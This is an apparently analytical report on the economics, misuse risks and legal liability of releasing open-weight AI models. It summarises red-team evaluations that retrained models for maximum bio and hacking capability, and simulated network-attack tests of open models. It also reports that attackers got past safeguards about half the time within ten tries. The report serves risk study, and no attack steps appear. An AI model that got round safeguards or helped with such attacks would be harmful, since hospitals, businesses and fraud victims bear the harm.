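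The 862.5 is still a real gain, because two sellers had each added a margin to what users paid and the release removed one of those margins. But the host could have removed it without a second model by paying the rival a flat fee of, say, 1,150 for unlimited use. The host would then charge 50 for hosting and be 125 better off than at the start. The rival would be 100 better off, users would gain just as much as from the free model, and nobody would spend 1,000 on a duplicate. Such a deal may fail for many reasons, including a host's reluctance to depend on a competitor.

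The release is excessive in this example because the new model duplicates one that users could already buy. If nobody had been selling an equivalent, the free model would have added 3,750 in value, of which the host would have received 2,500. A model that cost 3,000 to train would have been worth building, but the host wouldn't have trained it because its share was less than the cost. A host can therefore have too much incentive to copy an existing model and too little to build a new one.

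Once the company has paid to train the duplicate, giving it away adds 862.5, unless misuse harms other people by more than that.

The company that trained the model gains from releasing it only if it keeps enough of the hosting business. If other hosts took half of the new sales at the same price, the company would earn 1,250, only 25 more than before the release. If competition drove the price of hosting to zero, users would gain 5,000 and the company would earn nothing. Selling a complement can make up for giving away a model only if competitors can't easily supply the complement too.

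In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj analyse the AI industry using David Teece's 1986 work on who profits from an innovation. Teece looked at whether innovators can keep control of what they have learned and whether newcomers need assets that established firms own. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect secrecy and patents to give weak protection in AI. They expect established firms to keep their position through other assets: computing power, systems for serving models, private training data, data that users generate, safety procedures and control over benchmarks. A company with these assets can give away the model itself and still profit.

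They predict a concentrated market in which startups mostly build applications on a few firms' models. They argue that the best hope for open models may be a "rogue" technology giant that opens its models for selfish reasons, such as improving its other products, attracting scarce researchers or shaping industry standards. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that it would keep opening its models under competitive pressure.

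### Standards, outside help and recruits

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI as it had depended on Apple, whose rules limited what Meta could build for phones. This reason for releasing Llama is separate from selling a complement. If programmers everywhere build tools that fit Llama, Meta can use those tools and hire people who already know them. Meta had done this before with PyTorch, its software for training neural networks, which became widely used and later moved to the Linux Foundation. Meta published the weights of a newer model in October 2026 with support for running and retraining it using related tools, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

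A common standard saves other companies from duplicating work, and the standard's owner doesn't capture all of that benefit. The owner can, however, limit who shares in it. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which left small firms free to build on the model but restricted Meta's largest competitors. The owner can also stop releasing new models openly. When Meta launched its next model closed, developers who had built on Llama kept their copies but had no open successor from Meta to move to.

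Outsiders also improve an open model directly. Weeks after the first Llama release in 2023, an independent programmer published llama.cpp, which let the model run on an ordinary laptop. A leaked Google memo from that May, which Azoulay and colleagues discuss, argued that open-source developers would overtake the leading companies because adapting models was becoming so cheap. It named Meta as a clear winner because so many people were improving its model without pay.

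An article in ProMarket offers some evidence that company involvement encourages this kind of help. In the open-source AI projects it studied, contributions from outsiders rose after a new company began contributing and stayed higher over the following year. But companies may have joined projects that were already about to grow. The finding also applies only loosely to open weights, because outsiders can't correct the weights that Meta has already published the way they can correct shared code. They make altered copies instead, and the original developer benefits only if it learns something from them for its next model.

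Outside developers don't always adapt open models in the ways that would do the most good. Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, models a company that builds a general model and others that adapt it to particular uses (Leisten, 2025). When the model is open, each outside developer adapts it to its own needs and gives little weight to others who might have used a broader version. For example, a law firm might train a copy on its own contracts when slightly more varied training would have made the result useful to hundreds of firms. Closed developers, by contrast, tend to keep their models too general. Open models can also end up with too little specialisation overall if developers free-ride by waiting for someone else to do the work.

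In Leisten's model, both arrangements produce more AI models than a planner concerned with total welfare would choose. The original company can profit more by opening its AI model, even though it can't charge for access, because a community of developers does the adaptation work that the company would otherwise have to do.

Recruitment is harder to value. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that publishing openly earned the company respect and helped it attract technical staff. Researchers like others to use and build on their work, so openness can replace part of their pay. But after two years of Llama releases, Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025, so openness evidently didn't replace much of their pay there. Laboratories also compete largely for the same people, so if a release helps one laboratory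 recruit a researcher from another, its gain is mostly the other's loss.

### Weakening a paid product

A free model limits what a rival can charge even if no customer switches. If a customer values the best closed model at 100 and a free one at 70, and both cost the same to run, the closed developer can charge at most 30 above that cost. If a free model worth 90 comes out, that margin drops to 10. The customer gains the 20 that the closed developer loses.

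Investors have taken the threat seriously, though not always as the theory suggests. DeepSeek published an impressive open model in December 2024, and RedMonk recounts that 33 days later Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. The fall was temporary, and investors apparently feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, whereas Nvidia's strategy is based on the assumption that cheaper models increase chip sales.

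Lower prices help customers now, but they can affect which models exist later. *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models a business that can either pay for a closed model or run an open one itself. If the open model always reaches a fixed fraction of the closed model's performance, the business keeps buying the closed model. If the open model's quality doesn't depend on the closed model's, the business may choose it instead. The closed model's developer may then invest less in new technology, or invest more to stay ahead, depending on costs and demand.

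The theoretical model doesn't show that free AI models always speed up innovation or that they always undermine it. It also assumes that the open model is built by a community that isn't trying to maximise profit. That assumption fits volunteers better than Alibaba, which can consider its cloud sales when deciding how good to make its free model.

### Who has most reason to open?

A developer with the best model gives up more by publishing it than one whose model is no better than what people can already download. Habibi, an economist whose 2025 work Jamison and Yu build on, treats the decision as a trade-off between faster technological progress and immediate income from selling access. In Habibi's data on major releases, a model that scored 10 points higher on a 100-point benchmark than the best existing open model was about 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. But concern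 about misuse would produce the same pattern, because developers also have the most safety reasons to withhold their most capable models.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race with no customers or prices and reach a similar prediction. Each team, which may be a company or a country, cares only about its position relative to its strongest rival. A team that opens its model gains δ from the wider community, for example through bug fixes or easier recruitment. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. The team does best by opening if δ is at least as large as the resulting rise in its strongest rival's position.

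Suppose three teams stand at 100, 90 and 60, and any of them would gain 5 from the community by opening its model. If the leader opens and both rivals learn enough to advance by 8, the leader moves to 105 and the runner-up to 98. The lead shrinks from 10 to 7, so the leader stays closed. If the last team opens instead, it moves to 65, while the leader, which has little to learn from it, moves only to 102. The gap between them narrows from 40 to 37, so the last team opens. Even if the runner-up advances by 8, it would still be behind the leader, so its gain doesn't matter to the last team.

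If teams can open their models partially, the game always has a stable outcome, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If each team must choose between fully open and fully closed, a stable outcome with at least one open team may not exist. Checking whether one exists can become very hard as the number of teams grows, though this matters little in a race with only a few leaders.

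Mladenovic and colleagues also say that a stable outcome maximises total scientific progress when every team follows the opening rule. This doesn't follow from their definition of total progress, which is the sum of all the teams' positions. If the leader in the example opened, its position would rise by 5 and each rival's by 8, raising the total by 21, yet the leader stays closed. As long as a release sets nobody back, more openness means more total progress in this game. Because the game leaves out misuse and the cost of training duplicate models, it can show that teams are too closed but not that they are too open.

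### Does openness pay for itself?

Jamison and Yu tried to estimate what companies gain from being more open. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They used Hugging Face data to count the developers who built on each model every month. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, training data, architecture, and how easily outsiders could retrain and run it.

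In their economic model, a company first chooses how open to make its AI model, and then outside developers choose which AI model to build on. Each developer who adopts the company's model brings the company some value immediately. Adoption also gives the company knowledge that improves its next model, which attracts more developers.

The estimated effect of openness on adoption was 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Adoption is measured as the log odds of choosing a model relative to choosing none of the models in the sample. At the median quality of 0.169, the effect was about 3.9, so greater openness went with more adoption. The effect turned negative above a quality of about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest that many developers can't afford to run the strongest models themselves, so they gain less from full access to them. This gives companies near the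 frontier a reason to hold back besides the income they would lose.

They also found that having 100 more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality score of a company's next model, which is large given an average score of about 0.25. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Jamison and Yu's main result is that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost. They attribute the rest to long-run value, which they infer rather than observe. A company that maximises profit will keep increasing openness until the gain from a little more equals its cost. If that cost is 100 and the immediate gain is 40, the long-run gain must be 60, assuming the company chose correctly. But that 60 would also include any effect of a founder's ideals, a government subsidy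 or a mistake.

They also infer the cost. They first assume that each adopting developer is worth 2.5 to the company and find the cost that best explains the openness they observe. They then use that cost to estimate a developer's short-run worth, and get about 0.03. Repeating the calculation with the new figure until the assumed and estimated values agreed was numerically unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the main cost parameter from about 0.0016 to 211, although long-run value remained the larger part each time. The result coherently explains why companies might accept short-run losses, but it doesn't measure later profits.

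The study also can't show what a company gives up by publishing weights, because every model in the sample already had open weights. The models' openness differed in things like how permissive the licence was or how full the documentation was. A company stands to lose much more income by publishing its best closed model than by describing its training data.

Of the four main developers, only Qwen had a statistically significant short-run gain. That fits Alibaba's cloud business, where new users can soon become paying customers. The estimate for Meta was close to zero, as expected for a company that sold adverts rather than hosting. DeepSeek's estimate was too imprecise to tell whether it gained less than Qwen or considerably more.

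### Companies that changed course

Several companies have changed how they release models since August 2025, which gives these explanations a rough test.

| Date | Company | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2 |
| April 2026 | Meta | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model after years of open Llama releases |
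| July 2026 | Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than Kimi K2 |
| Summer 2026 | Alibaba | Opened Qwen 3.8-Max, previously closed, with commercial restrictions on the largest version |
| October 2026 | Meta | Published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |

Meta was becoming less open before Muse Spark, which it described at launch as "not suitable for open sourcing". RedMonk records that Meta published some Llama weights on the day it announced the models, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of a later model, Behemoth. In 2025 Meta also began offering paid-style developer access through a Llama API, which weakened Zuckerberg's point about not selling access.

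Meta then partly reversed the retreat. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported the release of a smaller open model, although RedMonk found that the weights were still "coming soon" when Meta announced it. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion parameters, which Meta promoted for coding and work as an agent.

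Advertising can't explain both decisions, because it was Meta's main business throughout. Habibi's trade-off explains them better. Meta may have thought in April that Muse Spark was good enough to sell, and by October it had less to lose, since strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were available to download. Meta itself claimed the lead only among American open models. Azoulay and colleagues' doubts about Meta also proved reasonable, though it would have been easy to overstate them between April and October. Still, one company's two changes of mind in six months are weak evidence for any theory, and Meta could also have needed the time to make the model safer to release.

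OpenAI is a harder case for the complement explanation, because it mainly sells access to models. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became popular, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models that August and launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. It reported that the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well on reasoning as o4-mini, one of its smaller paid models.

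Releasing gpt-oss probably cost OpenAI little revenue. Customers who wanted a free model could already download one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, and those who couldn't send their data to an outside company weren't buying OpenAI's API anyway. With gpt-oss, these customers could start with an OpenAI model and perhaps pay for a stronger one later. The release therefore fits the prediction that developers give away models much weaker than their best. It also shows how one company's open release can lead to another's, since each free model reduces the income the next developer would lose by publishing.

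Open weights also help Chinese developers overcome a lack of trust abroad. An American bank that would never send its records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. According to one report cited by RedMonk, Chinese open models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. But popularity alone doesn't pay for training, and RedMonk considers the finances of open-weight startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot even less certain than those of the closed American companies. Moonshot's tighter licence for Kimi K3 and Alibaba's restrictions on its largest model suggest that both want more of the income now that people use their models.

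State support lets these companies continue for longer. RedMonk says that China helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI through means such as an $8 billion national investment fund. In the hosting example, a subsidy of 300 would make it profitable to train a free duplicate costing up to 1,575, although the duplicate would still add only 862.5 to total welfare. A government may want something other than total welfare, such as national leadership in AI.

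Some critics accuse China of dumping, which usually means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. RedMonk thinks the term fits open weights no better than it fits open-source software. A company that uses low prices to drive out competitors normally plans to raise them afterwards, but it can't raise the price of weights that people have already downloaded. It can still keep its next model closed once its rivals are weaker and its customers have built their software around the free one.

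## Who bears the cost when a model is misused?

The commercial reasons for selling a model or giving it away don't depend on what criminals do with it. Alibaba gains a cloud customer whether or not somebody else uses the same Qwen model to write scam messages.

### Victims, insurers and taxpayers

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) used a survey of 5,173 American adults to estimate that 15.1 million people lost at least $68 billion to scams in 2025. In two-thirds of cases the victim recovered nothing. The median loss was $500, yet 46% of affected households reported at least moderate financial hardship. Gallup found that people in different age groups were scammed at similar rates, but older people seem to lose more. AARP, which represents older Americans, notes that people aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the $20.9 billion in internet crime losses that the FBI recorded for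 2025.

Nobody knows how much of these losses AI was responsible for. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, points out that these figures cover only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and reported it. The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all internet crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's number scaled up for unreported cases, not separate evidence. In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake as far as victims could tell, which would come to about $8 billion if those scams cost as much as the others. Some of the fraudsters would have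 stolen the money without AI, so even a perfect count would overstate the harm that AI added.

Banks' share of the loss depends on refund rules. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000 a claim. American law mostly covers payments that a thief makes from someone's account, not those that a fraudster persuades the owner to make. Social media platforms spend money removing scams but can also earn money from them. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.

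A company that is hacked pays for the repairs and the lost business. An insurer may cover part of this and recover the money through its customers' premiums. The losses can also spread to suppliers and the state. In 2025 an attack with no known link to AI stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan.

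The people shown in abusive imagery bear most of the harm, while schools and police spend time dealing with it. There is no credible estimate of its total financial cost. The harm from a biological attack would fall on patients, hospitals and governments, and no insurer could cover a pandemic. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats such an attack as credible but yet to happen, so there are no past losses from which to estimate its expected cost.

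### What comes back to the developer

Misuse can damage a developer's reputation, drive away its customers and expose it to new regulation and lawsuits. In January 2026 users of Grok, the closed chatbot made by xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator began investigating the social network X, where people were using the chatbot, and xAI restricted the image tool.

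Everyone knew which model had made those images, which is unusual. A fraud victim can't tell from a message which model wrote it, and someone who has lost $500 won't pay a lawyer to find out. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Customers don't have much reason to punish the developer either, because an accounting firm that buys a coding assistant loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model for fraud. And if a scandal leads to new regulation, the developer's rivals bear part of the cost because they have to comply too.

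Suppose misuse of a model causes harm of 100 million, and there is a 10% chance that the public connects the harm to the developer, which would then lose 40 million. The developer's expected cost is 4 million, or 4% of the harm. Suppose also that spending s million on safeguards reduces the harm to 100/(1 + s) million. A developer that bears a share χ of the harm minimises its total cost, s + 100χ/(1 + s) million, by choosing s = 10√χ − 1.

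| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending on safeguards | Remaining harm | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |

If the developer bears 4% of the harm, it stops after spending 1 million, because a second million would reduce the harm by another 16.7 million but save the developer only 0.67 million. Making it bear a quarter of the harm would achieve most of the possible improvement.

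Developers spend more on safeguards than this calculation predicts. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers that irritate paying customers, perhaps because large clients value caution or because its staff care about misuse. But protection that depends on such motives is uneven. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the institute's finding that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse.

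Other organisations can also prevent harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in favour of openness, lists banks that block suspicious payments, platforms that moderate posts, security firms that fix software flaws and suppliers that control dangerous materials. This is a good reason not to treat the model's own safeguards as the only defence. But a bank may then have to hire more fraud investigators because of a release that earned it nothing.

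### What the developer can still do after misuse begins

Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It closed the accounts and warned the victims. Only the provider of a closed model sees enough to report such cases, so a count of reported cases will make closed models look worse than open ones.

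Closing an account works best under vetted access, since an approved partner can't easily return under another name. A banned API customer may return within an hour using a stolen card. With open weights, a hosting company can ban its own customers, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves.

Imperfect safeguards also protect better when the provider monitors use. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a provider that closed an account after three attempts would cut the attacker's chance from 50% to about 19%. The attacker could open more accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they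 like.

### Why waiting looks cheap to society and expensive to a developer

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before release matters more because publishing weights is irreversible. That includes waiting to learn more about the harm, but a developer may value that delay differently than society would.

Suppose releasing a model brings total benefits of 100 and causes harm of either 20 or 200, with equal probability. Releasing it now is worth −10 on average. If a year of restricted use would reveal the true harm, society could wait and release the model only if the harm is 20. Waiting is worth 40 on average, ignoring the benefits lost during that year.

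The developer would earn 50 by releasing now but 25 by releasing in a year, because by then a rival with a harmless product would have taken half the customers. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, releasing now leaves it with 48 in the good case and 30 in the bad one. It would release in either case, so it gains nothing from learning which case is true, and waiting a year would cost it 25.

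Waiting would be the developer's better choice only if it bore more than 37.5% of the harm. If it had no rival and could still earn 50 in a year, the threshold would be 25%. Competition therefore makes a developer less cautious even if the developer's share of the harm stays the same.

Developers do sometimes delay a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and released it the following month. Commey recommends that a release committee write down what evidence would make it reopen its decision.

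### How much harm does a release add?

Marginal risk became the usual way to frame this question in 2024. A US executive order in October 2023 had given the Department of Commerce 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed at the time that many effects were ambiguous or hard to quantify, so people tended to fall back on the risks or benefits they already cared about most.

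In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. They asked analysts to name a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that existed without open models, and then show what open models added and how easily society could defend against it. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. The department's report that July also relied on marginal risk and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. Two years later, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

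OpenAI made an early attempt to estimate the worst-case risks of an open-weight model when it assessed gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

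The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It scored below o3 in hacking, and none of the models got through a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most biology tests.

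The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain those models to be dangerous and so did not measure how dangerous they could become. For biology, the comparison with o3 understates what the release added for most people. The team tested a version of o3 that complies with any request, as a stand-in for what an attacker might extract from the public version, but most people could use o3 only with its safeguards on and OpenAI watching. The biology tests also mostly used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous work.

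In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

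The size of the gap depends on who measures it. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models. On AISI's short tasks, it was about five months behind. In May, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported a gap of about eight months across five subjects, from hacking to mathematics. It had chosen its tests in advance and kept some of them private. A developer that wants to show that its release adds little therefore has some room to choose a convenient baseline.

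Moonshot's open models then improved quickly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. By December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its successor matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected networks. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to approved partners in June, and Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights in November, so on these tests vetted access kept that level of skill out of general circulation for about five months. Closed models had advanced further by then, and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2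 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult network.

For biology, the best evidence comes from trials with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group did better at growing cells, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

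Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. AI evidently helps novices more with answering questions than with hands-on work. Both trials used models that are now well behind the frontier, and both compared having AI with not having it. Decisions about access depend on how much an open model adds for someone who can already use a closed one, which neither trial measured.

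No study has converted any of these test scores into dollars of fraud, numbers of intrusions or deaths.

### "A rival will release it anyway"

A developer prevents little harm by withholding a model if an equally capable one will soon be available for download elsewhere. Developers have good reason to expect that one will be. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

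Developers who justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that someone else would release one anyway can make that prediction come true. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and both care about harm as much as society does. The first release causes harm of 100, the second adds none, and each developer gains 10 by releasing. Neither releases if each expects the other to hold back, because a gain of 10 isn't worth causing harm of 100. But if each expects the other to release, both do, and the harm of 100 occurs even though each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference to it.

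Even when a rival would release an equivalent model anyway, it would usually also do so later. If a model causes 10 units of harm a month and a rival would publish an equivalent in five months, releasing it now adds 50 units of harm. Defenders also lose five months of preparation. Small increases in risk compound too. If each release raises expected harm by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

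Honest mistakes are also more likely to lead to a harmful release when several developers decide separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

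Wrongly withholding a useful model matters far less than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of withholding a model that would do more good than harm, all five will withhold it only once in 100,000 cases. Independent decisions therefore rarely keep a useful model from being released, but they are a poor safeguard against the release of a dangerous one.

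The 41% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a bad release would be closer to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position should ask why the others have held back, and sometimes defer to the group even when their own judgement favours going ahead. A company whose profit depends on being first would find this advice hard to follow, and following it would do harm if the others were holding back only to protect their income.

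The claim about rivals is also relevant to what governments can achieve. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software Drupal and a supporter of open weights, accepts in *Responsibility follows control* that the strongest argument for restricting a release is that it can't be undone. Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected one eventually would.

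### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders can use the same model, since both exploiting a flaw and fixing it start with finding it. Supporters of wide access argue that defenders outnumber attackers, and that one fix can protect everyone who installs it. An open model also lets a hospital or bank check its systems without sending private code to another company, and it won't refuse legitimate work the way commercial APIs did after the Hugging Face break-in.

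The main argument for restricting access at first is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 400 serious flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit each flaw until somebody fixes it. If defenders get it five months early and fix 70% of the flaws, only 120 are left when attackers get access. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, which is consistent with this reasoning.

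A head start helps only those who receive it or who install the fixes. A large software company can repair its product in days, while a small clinic may run an old version for years. Open models can also now attack targets like the clinic, since the network Kimi K3 broke into was small and weakly defended. Attacks are becoming cheap too. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Defenders benefit from the same low prices, but they still need staff to test and install each fix.

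The effect of releasing a model depends largely on who gains from it. A hostile state may already have comparable tools, in which case the release adds little to its abilities. The same release may add a lot to the abilities of small criminal groups and small security teams. Commey points out that a release can narrow the gap between actors with many resources and those with few while raising the total amount of dangerous capability. Hacking may therefore increase even if the skill is spread more evenly.

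Attackers have a clearer time advantage in biology than in software. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. The main defenders, such as public health agencies and vaccine laboratories, are also fewer and easier to identify, so a developer could give them vetted access without publishing the weights.

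Restricting access can still hold back medical research, much of which has nothing to do with defence against attacks. A university laboratory in a poor country may never reach the top of a company's approval list, even if its work on a neglected disease could save many lives. The laboratory trial also suggests that attackers still face physical obstacles. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders, which would guard against misuse of both open and closed models. DNA suppliers and the governments that supervise them, rather than AI developers, would pay for that screening unless the law provides otherwise.

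## Does the law make developers pay for misuse?

A crime victim can sue the criminal, but criminals are often anonymous, abroad or broke. The developer of an AI model that helped them may have billions of dollars and be easier to find and to sue in the United States. A victim there would normally sue the developer for negligence, which makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, is mostly made by judges and differs from state to state. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

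Suppose a hacker uses a model to break into a hospital and lock its computers. The hospital loses $5 million in income, and a patient dies because an ambulance has to go elsewhere. To win a lawsuit against the developer, the hospital and the patient's family must each show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm even though the hacker chose to attack, and that the law compensates their kind of loss.

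### A duty to strangers

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care to the people it endangers, including strangers. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that nobody disputes that duty in most negligence cases.

Judges make exceptions, though, for ordinary businesses whose customers later do harm. Courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have valid driving licences. In its influential summary of tort law, the American Law Institute urges similar caution about suits against gun shops for failing to screen customers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that some courts have also protected gun makers, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun companies over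 crimes committed with their products, but it has passed no such law for AI developers.

A developer would compare its model to a car, but the hospital might cite a 2008 ruling by Florida's supreme court that laboratories holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The comparison to anthrax is stronger for a model that can attack a hospital network by itself than for one that drafts emails.

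Software companies can owe a duty to strangers too. The messaging company Snap offered a feature that displayed a user's speed, and a user driving at high speed hit another car. The other driver sued Snap, and in 2022 Georgia's supreme court ruled that a maker's duty can extend to foreseeable misuse of its product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* treats liability for that feature as a crack in the "liability wall" that has long protected software companies.

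Because judges decide whether a duty exists, a developer can often end a case on this point before the victim sees any of its internal documents.

### Reasonable care

A jury usually decides whether the developer was careful enough. Choi explains that ignorance of a common safety technique is no defense, and neither is following industry practice if the whole industry is careless. But the law doesn't expect developers to adopt cutting-edge research, and experts may disagree about what careful development involves. Choi suggests that courts could apply the standard they use for doctors, who are not negligent if they follow one of several accepted schools of thought.

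Under a rough formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. If a $2 million filter would cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 2%, it would prevent $3 million of harm on average, so a developer that left it out would be negligent.

A jury could easily find a closed provider careless if the provider ignored its own warnings about the hacker. If the hospital sued a publisher of open weights instead, it would have to argue that the publisher should have tested the model more, trained it differently or not released it.

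If a plaintiff argues that the release itself was negligent, the jury has to compare all of its benefits and harms. By that test, the release in case A from the first section looks reasonable and the one in case B looks negligent, but no real jury would have the figures given in those cases.

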